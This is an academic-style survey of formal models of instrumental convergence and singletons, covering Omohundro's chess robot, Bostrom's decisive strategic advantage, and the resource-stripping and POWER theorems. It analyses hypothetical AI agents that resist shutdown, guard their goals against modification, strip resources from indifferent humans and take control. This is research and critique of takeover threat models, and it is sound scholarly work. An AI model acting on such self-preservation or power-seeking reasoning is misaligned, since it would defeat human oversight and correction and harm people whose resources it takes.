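# Formal models of singleton formation and instrumental convergence in advanced AI

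## The informal arguments and what a model of them needs

Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many different agents are likely to pursue them. A final goal is whatever an agent values for its own sake. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Both ideas took shape between about 2002 and 2014, when a few writers tried to work out how an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human would behave. Together they lead to the familiar worry that a machine built for a harmless purpose could gather power as a means to that purpose, become more powerful than everyone else and end up in charge.

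The original arguments were made in prose and thought experiments. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares called them intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and their paper is one of several attempts to restate parts of them mathematically. The original arguments are more qualified than the familiar version of the worry, and some of those qualifications matter a good deal when formalizing them.

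### Drives and convergent means

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his account, such systems will model their own operation and improve themselves, clarify their goals and protect them from modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

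Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot, which he used in a ten-minute talk in 2008 (transcript published as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). Suppose the robot's only goal is to win games of chess, and it has no malice or survival instinct. A faster algorithm would improve its play in every future game, so it has a reason to rewrite its own code. A careless rewrite that changed its goal would spoil every future game by the standard of its current goal, so it also has a reason to protect that goal. Shutdown is one of the worst outcomes by the same standard, because a robot that is switched off wins nothing. More space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, and a goal that covers only chess gives the robot no reason to avoid taking them from people.

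Omohundro allowed that an agent might alter its own goals in three cases. The first two are when the goals refer to their own contents and when storing them takes a lot of resources. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, arises only when there are other agents. In a conflict, an agent may gain by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge harms the agent itself, and letting its rivals see this, because its threat to retaliate then becomes credible.

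Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later condensed the self-protection argument: if a machine's goal is to play good chess, and it plays none when it is off, it should try to stay on. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew understands this easily, while very smart people still argue against it vociferously. The inference is valid, but most of the serious disagreement is over its premise, that real systems have goals of this kind and nothing else in them that would weigh against staying on.

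Nick Bostrom gave the idea its present name, instrumental convergence, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis is that certain instrumental values raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He described five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources. He disliked the word "drive" because a means can be fairly convergent among humans, as filing tax returns is, without people having a drive to do it.

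Each of the five has qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and software that can copy itself may have no stake in any particular body. But Bostrom extended the argument about resources even to an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Such an agent could go on acquiring resources without limit to check and recheck the count, provided that checking sacrifices nothing it values and it has nothing better to do.

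Neither writer made much of the word "power", but later authors did, because most items on both lists look like forms of it. Resources and information plainly add to what an agent can do, and, as Tarsney observes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything. "Agents seek power" is therefore a rewording of the original claims. It can also be read as a stronger or weaker claim, since, as Thorstad stresses in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a means can be useful without agents pursuing it, and agents can pursue it without doing so to a catastrophic degree.

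### The singleton and the decisive lead

The second line of argument is about world order. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a single agency at the top that can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

The definition doesn't mention AI. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself, if it coordinated behaviour tightly enough. A singleton can contain many kinds of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. Bostrom writes that singletons "could be good, bad, or neutral". A good one could end arms races and other coordination failures that independent powers may be unable to solve. A bad one is dangerous because it lacks the usual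 correctives, since there is no better-run neighbour to overtake it or take in people who want to leave.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Much of his support comes from arguments that don't involve runaway AI, such as the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies, and the possibility that a catastrophe would create demand for world government. Only one of his routes involves a technological leader, and he presented it as a possibility. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, he wrote, "could use its technological superiority to prevent other agencies from catching up".

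His book *Superintelligence* (2014) called that lead a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom asked separately whether any project will obtain such an advantage and whether a project that has one will use it to form a singleton. On the first question, he argued that the faster AI capabilities take off, the wider the gap between the leader and the next project. In the historical cases he looked at, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years.

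### Three claims

The familiar worry therefore runs together three claims:

- (a) Agents with most final goals seek power.
- (b) One party can get arbitrarily far ahead of the others.
- (c) A party that is far ahead takes control and keeps it.

The three claims need different mathematics. Claim (a) is about choice, and a model of it needs a precise account of goals, options and what "most" means. Claim (b) is about growth, and a model of it depends little on the parties' goals. Claim (c) is about conflict and bargaining, where one side's best action depends on what the other side will do.

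Someone could accept (a) and still reject (b), because knowing that every agent seeks resources doesn't tell us how well any of them will succeed. Equally matched rivals may keep one another from pulling ahead for a very long time. Whether one does pull ahead depends on how steeply results increase with effort and how fast inventions leak, which are facts about technology. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose reply Grace printed beside her summary, argued against (b) that new technologies normally spread, at least by sale or lease, and that a small group that keeps its invention to itself still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. (Even that jump would bring the team only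 to the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, which Christiano noted in the comments is a modest fraction of world output.) The essay *Paths to singleton* adds that followers may be able to repeat research they know has worked faster than the leader can explore the unknown.

The gap between (b) and (c) is wider because it contains at least three unstated steps: the lead has to be large enough, the leader has to use it, and the resulting control has to last.

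On the first step, no lead is decisive in itself. The EA Forum (2020) entry on the term points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed even about a historical case, the American monopoly on atomic weapons after 1945. One thought that the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities early and without restraint. Another answered that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing a large part of its territory, its army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Counterfactual history won't settle this, but the exchange shows how much depends on the weaker side's resilience, which no growth equation includes.

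The Americans did not use their lead. They tried a diplomatic plan instead, which, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, collapsed when Stalin saw that the Soviet bloc would be outvoted on the Security Council. Four decades of Cold War followed. Bostrom replies in the same article that many of the things that restrain human leaders would not restrain a machine. Humans are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. An agent whose utility is proportional to its resources is indifferent to that bet, and takes it once the odds are slightly better than even. This is a good reply if AI systems have utilities of that shape, which is a further assumption. Strong parties also have reasons for restraint other than risk aversion. Today they mostly trade with weak ones because conquest is expensive and destroys much of the victim's value, though *Paths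 to singleton* suggests that both obstacles might shrink for an AI able to copy itself onto captured hardware.

On permanence, Bostrom said only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies allow it to suppress internal challenges.

In one respect, the first claim also depends on the third. Bostrom's strongest version of the first claim, that an agent would seek unlimited resources, is explicitly about a superintelligent singleton, which has no serious rivals. For agents that may face others of similar power, he wrote, strategic considerations complicate the convergent reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The strongest version therefore assumes that the third claim has already come true. A model that derives power-seeking for a lone agent is limited to the same setting.

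### The mathematical tools

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a plan is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable the plan makes each outcome:

$$EU(\text{plan}) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \text{plan})\, u(o)$$

For example, a robot that assigns 1 to winning and 0 to everything else prefers a plan with a 60% chance of winning to one with a 50% chance.

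Omohundro argued for describing advanced agents this way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money on every lap. A theorem from economics shows more generally that an agent is open to losses with no compensating benefit if it does not behave as if it maximised expected utility. A self-improving machine would have reason to remove such weaknesses. It is doubtful how much this proves. Bostrom noted of the parallel argument about incoherent beliefs that an agent loses little by staying incoherent if it never meets a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. Tarsney adopts expected utility as a working assumption but is openly sceptical of attempts to prove that every well-optimised agent must satisfy it. The assumption is attractive for studying (a) because it places no restrictions on the content of the goals.

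A Markov decision process adds time. The agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state, and what can happen next depends only on the present state and the action. The agent maximises a discounted sum,

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount rate $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today; with $\gamma = 0.5$ it is worth about 0.001, and an agent like that has very little to gain by preventing a shutdown ten steps away.

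Growth is usually modeled with a differential equation, which gives how fast a quantity changes as a function of its present size. Let $A$ be a project's capability, starting at 1. If $dA/dt = A$, then $A$ grows exponentially and reaches about 2.7 at $t = 1$; if $dA/dt = A^2$, it becomes infinite by then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) tabulates many such cases and shows that small changes in the assumed returns can determine whether growth stays finite at every date. No real quantity becomes infinite. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), limiting conditions in practice slow growth well before the date when the equation would give an infinite value, and the curve becomes S-shaped. The equation therefore describes, at best, the period before those limits take effect.

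Finally, a game consists of players, the choices each can make, and the payoff to each player from every combination of choices. An equilibrium is a combination in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose two AI systems each get 3 if both only trade and 1 if both prepare for war. If only one prepares, it attacks and gets 4, while its victim gets 0. Preparing for war is better for each system whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the one where both get 1, although both would prefer 3. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Paths to singleton* describes a version of it among AIs that could retool from trade to conflict.

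### What to ask of a model

The first of four questions to ask about any model built with these tools is what its variables stand for. "Resources" might mean money, computing hardware, energy or algorithms, and a result that holds for one can fail for another. For example, a thief can copy an algorithm without depriving the owner of it, which is impossible with a power station.

The second question is what the modeller assumed. If the modeller stipulates that the first developer to finish a race wins everything, then (c) is a premise, and the model is no evidence for it. Tarsney similarly objects that earlier theorems on power-seeking rely on substantial assumptions about the agent's goals or environment, which limits their support for a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. The third question is which of the model's results are not already obvious from its assumptions.

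The last thing to specify is what observation would count against the model. Observation cannot refute a theorem, so evidence can bear only on whether its assumptions fit actual agents. In the chess robot example, the variables are games won and whether the machine is on. Omohundro assumed a capable planner whose goal covers only future games, and derived a preference for staying on. Suppose engineers build such a planner and it lets them switch it off, though it could have stopped them without any loss to its goal. A defender of the argument can reply that its goal must have included some deference to engineers. Unless there is a way to identify the goal without relying on the robot's behaviour, that reply is always available and no behaviour could refute the model.

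## An agent that divides resources among regions

Resources are probably the easiest to model of the things Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced agents to want, because they can be added up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled them partly to answer Tipler and others, who had replied to the original arguments by claiming that the universe is so rich in resources that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They therefore ask whether an agent has any reason to disturb a region it doesn't care about.

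### Regions, resources and utility

The model's universe consists of $n$ regions, each in one of finitely many states. At every time step, the agent divides its stock of resources among the regions and picks an action for each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's current state then determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. Regions affect each other only through the common stock. For example, burning a forest in one region may give the agent more energy to build with in another, but the smoke does not affect the other region.

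Resources in the model include energy and matter, but also technology, which the model treats as something that makes new actions available. Space travel also requires resources, so the agent cannot affect a distant region until it has obtained and used whatever the journey requires.

The agent's utility is a sum of separate utilities, one for each region, and depends only on the final state of the universe:

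$$U(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy makes this largest. The model is deterministic, so the agent knows exactly what outcome each strategy produces. It is indifferent to region $i$ if $U_i$ has the same value in every state of that region. Anything it does in such a region is meant to increase its utility from other regions.

### The theorem

In the theorem, a null action is one that yields no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action within one region. Every step returns everything the agent puts in, and at least one step returns something extra.

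Suppose the agent is indifferent to region $i$, and let $u$ be the most utility it can get from all the other regions without resources from $i$. Suppose also that there is a plan $b$ for the other regions and a cheap lunch $c$ in region $i$ such that:

1. $c$ uses only resources that $b$ leaves free;
2. $c$ supplies the extra resources that $b$ needs, when it needs them;
3. $U(b) > u$.

Then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region $i$.

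The proof is short. A strategy that takes nothing from region $i$ earns at most $u$ elsewhere, plus a constant for region $i$. Carrying out $b$ and $c$ together earns more than $u$ elsewhere, plus the same constant. So a strategy that takes nothing from region $i$ is never optimal. If the lunch is available but not useful, a weaker theorem guarantees only that some optimal strategy takes it; others may not.

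Another theorem covers an agent that cares about region $i$ to a limited extent. Let $\Delta u_i$ be the difference in the agent's utility between the region's best and worst states. The conclusion still holds if $U(b) > u + \Delta u_i$.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say openly that none of this is difficult or meant to surprise. But the theorem is also weaker than some of the prose around it. Their introduction has rational agents tending "to seize all available resources", whereas the theorem guarantees a single action that yields resources. That could be putting a solar panel on a roof, or buying something from the residents at a fair price. (Solar panels are in fact their example of a cheap lunch, since the panels eventually repay the energy it took to make them. Strictly, the definition requires full repayment at every step, so the example works only if one step is long enough to include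 both the building and the repayment.)

### The Bit Universe

The stripping happens in the paper's toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of $m$ bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means disordered. At each step the agent can burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

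Suppose the agent gives region $h$ a weight of zero and cares about the others. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the other regions start with at least $m$ 0s in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in $h$, or all but one. For example, take two regions of eight bits, with the valued one all 0s. The agent can set all eight valued bits to 1 by burning all of $h$, but if it leaves $h$ alone it can set at most four, because it has to burn the other four to do so.

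The agent strips $h$ almost completely because the 0s in the valued region require at least as many bits as $h$ can supply, and because the agent loses nothing by burning bits. If the valued region had only three 0s left, the agent could burn three bits of $h$, finish its task and leave the other five alone without losing anything.

A positive weight doesn't preserve $h$ either. The agent never leaves two 0s in $h$, because it could burn one and use the energy to set the other to 1. At most one bit therefore remains 0, and the rest end as 1 or X, whatever the inhabitants of $h$ might have preferred.

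### A forest and a factory

Suppose an agent values a factory and is indifferent to a forest. It has 20 units of energy, and each unit it spends on the factory is worth 1 to it. Clearing the forest takes 3 units and yields 10. If the agent leaves the forest alone it gets 20, and if it clears the forest it gets 20 − 3 + 10 = 27, so it clears the forest. It would do the same for a net gain of 0.1, because it places no value on the forest. It would leave the forest alone if clearing it took more than 10 units, and at exactly 10 it would have no preference.

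Even if an asteroid elsewhere yields 1,000 units, the agent has reason to mine it and then clear the forest as well. The forest would be safe if the 3 units needed to clear it could yield more elsewhere, but an agent that has just collected 1,000 units has enough for both, which answers Tipler's argument. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that each square metre of land receives around $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and carries around $10^8$ joules in living matter, or about ten days' worth of sunlight. Anyone who expects an indifferent superintelligence to leave the Earth alone has to argue that taking this energy would require resources worth more than the energy itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares was executive director, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015) and concluded that indifference to people's goals is enough to create incentives to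 exploit them or compete with them.

Now suppose the agent values the standing forest at $v$ and the cleared forest at nothing. It clears the forest if $10 - 3 > v$, so it is sure to leave the forest alone only if $v > 7$. This threshold rises with the value of the energy, and if each unit were worth 100 in the factory, it would be 700. A moderate concern for the forest therefore protects it only when the agent has no much better use for the energy.

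### How likely is indifference?

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the indifferent case but finds it unremarkable, comparing it to his own willingness to grind coffee beans because he cares little for their welfare. But the original thesis also covers agents that care about people, and for those the outcome depends on how much they care. Thorstad sees no reason why designers wouldn't give the human region of the Bit Universe a large weight, in which case resources would flow towards people. He adds that most actors move resources from one place to another, and often should. The alarming case is a transfer big enough to disempower humanity permanently, and the theorems don't show that an agent is likely to face one it would accept.

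He is right that the theorems leave open how often $v$ is small. But a large weight isn't sufficient for safety, because the agent must also value the same things about the region as its inhabitants do. An agent that cares intensely about the number of 1s in $h$, for example, will fill $h$ with 1s, which helps the inhabitants only if they value 1s.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this mismatch in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. A shared constraint limits how high the attributes can be at the same time. They prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower one slightly, which would let it raise an attribute in its objective.

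One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. Suppose each starts at 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement raises each of them to about 7.1 and reduces diversity and well-being to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1. It does this without being instructed to harm the community, because its objective omits well-being.

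This result doesn't require additive utility, but it makes the strong assumption that lowering any unmentioned attribute always frees resources for the others, as if clearing a forest always yielded resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave that as a condition to check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a human who can keep revising the objective can end up better off, at least in theory.

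### Changing the assumptions

The proof for an indifferent agent works without additive utility, because it uses only the fact that region $i$ makes no difference to the agent's utility. The other regions' utilities could combine in any way. Additivity matters for agents that care about the region. Suppose the factory is worth half as much to the agent once the forest is gone. Clearing the forest would then leave the agent with 13.5 instead of 20, so the agent doesn't clear it. This protection grows with the factory's value, whereas a fixed concern of 8 no longer protects the forest once the energy can add more than 8 to the agent's utility elsewhere.

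The assumption that the agent knows how many resources each action takes is less realistic. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is "more or less omniscient", and that the theorems may have little bearing on which strategies a limited algorithm would find. Suppose that clearing the forest yields 10 units of resources but takes either 3 or 19, with equal probability. Clearing takes 11 on average, so an agent that can't find out more leaves the forest alone. But if the agent can survey the forest first using 0.5 units, it should. Half the time it will learn that clearing takes only 3 and gain 7, so it gains 3 on average after subtracting the resources used for the survey. Uncertainty therefore protects the forest only if surveying takes too many resources to be worthwhile.

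Defence can reverse the result. If people live in the forest and their defences raise the cost of clearing it from 3 to 12, clearing would leave the agent with 18 instead of 20, so it leaves them alone, although it still values the forest at nothing. Much less defence is enough if they are also willing to trade. Suppose they will sell the same 10 units for 5. Buying leaves the agent with 25, which is less than the 27 it gets if clearing costs 3, but more than the 24 it gets if clearing costs 6. The defences only have to raise the cost of clearing above the asking price.

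Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept the point about trade, and expect trade to stop once an agent has a decisive strategic advantage and can take far more by force. But their model treats the resources needed to take something as a given number, while real people decide whether to fight back. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models that decision. An AI that puts zero weight on human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and can buy it or steal it. If it steals, the humans can punish it, but they also lose something by doing so. They will punish it only if they would lose less that way than they lose from the theft. The AI knows this, so it trades if they would punish theft and steals otherwise.

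Thompson also argues that even an AI too strong to punish may limit what it takes from people. If people can flee to a rival AI, the AI loses future income by robbing them. If they can't flee, a patient AI still does better by taking part of their output every year than by ruining them. The forest example fails to account for this, because its trees yield once and never grow back. But the argument requires human output to be worth more to the AI than whatever it could produce itself with the same land and energy, which seems doubtful to me as a default assumption for a superintelligence.

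The last assumption is that resources never lose their value. Suppose each unit after the twentieth adds only 0.1 to the factory's worth. Clearing the forest is then worth 0.7 instead of 7. An indifferent agent still clears it, but any concern above 0.7 is enough to save it. Indifference is harmless only if the value of more resources falls to zero, as it does in the Bit Universe when no 0s remain to set.

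Diminishing value gives an AI more reason to cooperate when force might fail. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If its utility is proportional to its resources, humans must offer it more than half the universe to secure its cooperation. If its utility is $1 - e^{-0.01w}$, where $w$ is its wealth in dollars, about $394 is enough, even if it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay. The AI must consider payment more likely than a successful takeover, so the deal fails if it is nearly certain of winning.

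Whether AI systems would value resources this way is an open question. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon describes an AI that wants copies of some genome, up to a limit of $n$. If $n$ is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole. She suggests that most designs may have utilities that flatten out, so that the drive for resources is general but "sublinear". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that extreme amounts of resources would stay useful for many open-ended goals, since they add to an agent's ability to process information and change the world. Both can be true, because each extra unit of energy can be worth something but less than the one before. An indifferent agent that is sure of success would clear the forest as long as the extra energy is worth something to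 it.

### Is the environment too specific?

Tarsney uses this model as his example of a theorem that assumes too much about the environment. He points to the discrete regions and to the particular rules for how each evolves and how one step's allocation generates the next step's resources. He is right to object if the theorem is treated as a proof of the general thesis. The rules are quite flexible, though, since an action can have any effect within its region and return any resources. The separation between regions and the agent's position outside the world it acts on are tighter restrictions. Because the agent isn't part of any region, the model handles survival badly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent the agent's death only by adding a rule, which they call ad hoc, that certain states take away all its useful actions.

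The regional model has the advantage of dealing with resources directly. Thorstad notes that most later theorems build instead on the framework of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), which defines power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. That definition still has to be connected to energy or money. In his own general framework, Tarsney calls the connection "a bit more tenuous" for resources than for survival or information, because it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that a resource helps with every end. The regional model doesn't need that supposition. Its condition 3 requires that the resources help with the agent's goal, which one can check for a given goal, and people can estimate in joules how much energy the agent would use and gain.

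The theorem applies to one utility function at a time and includes no rule for deciding when one set of goals is larger than another. A claim about most agents needs such a rule, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares are interpreting the theorem when they write that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources.

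## Optimal behaviour in a network of states

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* provides a way to count the goals for which an action is optimal. Alexander Turner and four colleagues published it in 2021, after a narrower first version in 2019. The world in their model is a Markov decision process, with no regions or stocks of resources, and the agent knows exactly how it works. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state. Turner and colleagues keep the network of states fixed and vary the rewards to see which actions tend to be optimal.

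The main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can shut down, go left or go right. Shutdown is permanent. Left and right each lead through an entrance state into a room with two states, and there is no way back to the start. In the right-hand room, the agent can move between the two states, R1 and R2, or stay in either. In the left-hand room, it can stay in L1, but from L2 it must return to L1 at the next step.

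### Visits and values

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Each policy, followed from a given starting point, produces a *visit distribution*, which records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{e}_{s_t}$$

Here $\mathbf{e}_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step $t$ and 0 for all the others. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in shutdown can only stay there, which gives 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to that state. From L1 the agent has two options. It can stay, which gives 10 visits to L1, or alternate between L1 and L2, which gives about 5.3 visits to L1 and 4.7 to L2. From R1 it has three, because it can also move to R2 and remain there, which gives 1 visit to R1 and 9 to R2.

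The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of the visits to each state multiplied by the reward there. The agent's options in a state are therefore a set of visit distributions, and the best one for its goal is the one with the highest total. Some options are never the only best choice and can usually be ignored. For example, alternating between R1 and R2 can't beat staying in whichever has the higher reward.

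### POWER

The best total an agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, written $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$, measures its ability to achieve one goal. To cover a range of goals, Turner and colleagues average over a distribution of them:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\!\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts the present reward $R(s)$ because the agent gets it whatever it does next. For example, suppose a state gives a reward of 10 once and then leads straight to shutdown, while rewards elsewhere are random numbers between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the state's average total is 14.5, more than twice what the agent can expect from R1, although the agent has no choices left. After subtraction and rescaling, its POWER is 1/2, the same as shutdown's. The factor in front turns the total into an average per future step. Without it, the figures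 would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

Now let every state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. In shutdown the agent gets the same reward at every step, which averages 1/2. From R1 it can get the higher of two rewards at every later step, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. From L1 it can get the higher of two rewards at the next step, but if that means going to L2, it must spend the step after that in L1. Its average reward therefore alternates between 2/3 and 1/2.

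| State | Average best total at γ = 0.9 | POWER | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 5.00 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 5.79 | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.59 |
| R1 | 6.50 | 2/3 | 0.67 |

The left-hand figure depends on how patient the agent is. An agent that cares almost entirely about the next step has nearly as much POWER in L1 as in R1, because both offer a choice of two next states.

POWER can't exceed the expected maximum reward across all states, which is 8/9 for eight states with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent reaches that ceiling if it can get to every state in one step and stay there. If two states can each be reached from the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$, or 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. So for a patient agent, only moves that are slow or impossible to undo can change POWER much.

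In a deterministic world, a simpler existing measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach after a given number of steps. Turner and colleagues object that someone has to choose the number of steps, and that two states can have the same count even when only one of them lets the agent choose its early and late rewards independently. Their own measure, POWER, assumes the agent follows the best possible policy, whether or not the agent could find it. For example, some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues define a variant that uses only the policies the agent knows about.

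### Reshuffling the rewards

POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If the only goal is to be in shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. The ranking in the table holds when goals are drawn uniformly, so someone with different beliefs about the agent's goals could reject it.

The orbit of a goal is the set of all versions of it produced by rearranging its rewards among the states. With eight states, a goal that gives each state a different reward has 8! = 40,320 versions, while a goal that assigns 1 to one state and 0 to the rest has only eight. An action A is optimal "for most" goals, compared with B, if in every orbit at least as many versions favour A as favour B. A probability distribution over goals also has an orbit, and the same definitions apply.

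"At least as numerous" is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", because it allows a tie and allows many versions to favour neither action. But the definition is strong in that it covers every orbit, including those of unusual goals.

To show that one side wins or ties every such vote, Turner and colleagues look for a relabelled copy of the other side's options among its own. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns the two options from L1, staying and alternating, into two of the three options from R1. They then say that R1's options *contain a copy* of L1's. The relabelling must consist of pairwise swaps, so that applying it twice restores the original.

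If a goal makes L1 worth more than R1, swapping its rewards makes R1 worth more, because R1 has copies of all the options that made L1 valuable. Each version that favours the left thus has its own partner that favours the right, so the left can't be favoured by more versions than the right. A version that favours the right, however, need not have a partner that favours the left. For example, if L1 and L2 each give a reward of 0.6, R2 gives 1 and R1 gives 0, then at $\gamma = 0.9$ the right is worth 9 and the left 6. After the swap, the right is worth 6 and the left about 4.7, because the left can collect the reward of 1 only at every other step, so both versions favour the right.

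### The theorems

Three results follow, each with its own conditions.

- **States.** If the options from state $s$ contain a copy of the useful options from $s'$ (those that are the unique best choice for some goal), then $s$ has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate.
- **Actions.** Suppose the options after action $a$ contain a copy of those after $a'$. If the agent cannot return to its present state after $a'$, then $a$ leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions. If the states beyond the two actions are accessible only by taking one of them now, then $a$ is also optimal for most goals. Both hold at every discount rate.
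- **Final states.** For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the state or cycle in which it settles matters. If one set of such endings contains a copy of another, and the remaining useful endings share no states with either set, then settling in the larger set is optimal for most goals.

The result about actions applies to left and right in the example, so going right tends to be optimal however patient the agent is. But the result requires symmetries that Turner and colleagues describe as "hard-to-satisfy". The result about final states applies to many more environments, and their claim about shutdown depends on it. If an agent can stay forever in any of several states, then for any one of those states, most goals make it optimal to settle elsewhere. Shutdown leads to no other state, so a robot tends to avoid it altogether, whereas it may still pass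 through a given spot in a room without staying there.

The ranking of right over left over shutdown doesn't hold at every discount rate, although Thorstad presents it as if it does. Suppose $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1, and take the eight goals that assign −1 to one state and 0 to the others. If the −1 is on shutdown, going left is optimal and shutting down isn't. If it is on the left-hand entrance or on L1, shutting down is optimal and going left isn't, because an agent that goes left can't avoid either state. In the other five cases both actions are optimal. Shutting down is therefore optimal for seven of the goals, and going left for six. The theorem about actions doesn't apply, since going left involves a step in the entrance that has no counterpart on the way to shutdown. For an agent that maximises average reward, a single bad step in the entrance doesn't matter, so each action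 is optimal for seven goals.

With uniform random rewards and an agent that maximises average reward, going right is optimal about 47% of the time, going left 29% and shutting down 24%. A result about "most" reward functions can therefore still leave shutdown optimal for almost a quarter of them. The share for which shutdown is optimal falls as the number of alternatives rises. In the paper's Pac-Man example, the player dies at once by going left but can reach thousands of other endings by going elsewhere. Dying at once is not optimal for most reward functions, though few of these resemble the game's real score.

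None of these results is about resources or other people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, but they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. Later work extends POWER to several agents. Thorstad points out that the theorems are fully compatible with an agent that regards shutdown as best and shuts itself down. The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal and has a full view of its environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop both assumptions and rely instead on a property called retargetability.

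### When more POWER is a detour

POWER is an average of optimal values, but this definition does not guarantee that optimal agents seek POWER. Appendix B of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a counterexample, which Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats.

An agent can go north or north-east. For uniform random rewards and $\gamma$ approaching 1, north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and north-east to one with POWER 2/3. But going north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and going north-east with probability 2/3.

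These numbers come from a small road map. North leads to a hilltop, where the agent can stay or walk on to a junction. North-east leads directly to the junction, from which the agent can go to either of two valleys and stay there. The agent can have the best of three final states from the hilltop, but only the better of two from the junction. The largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4. But two times out of three the best of the three states is a valley, which the direct road reaches a step sooner, so the agent usually doesn't need the extra choice that the hilltop offers.

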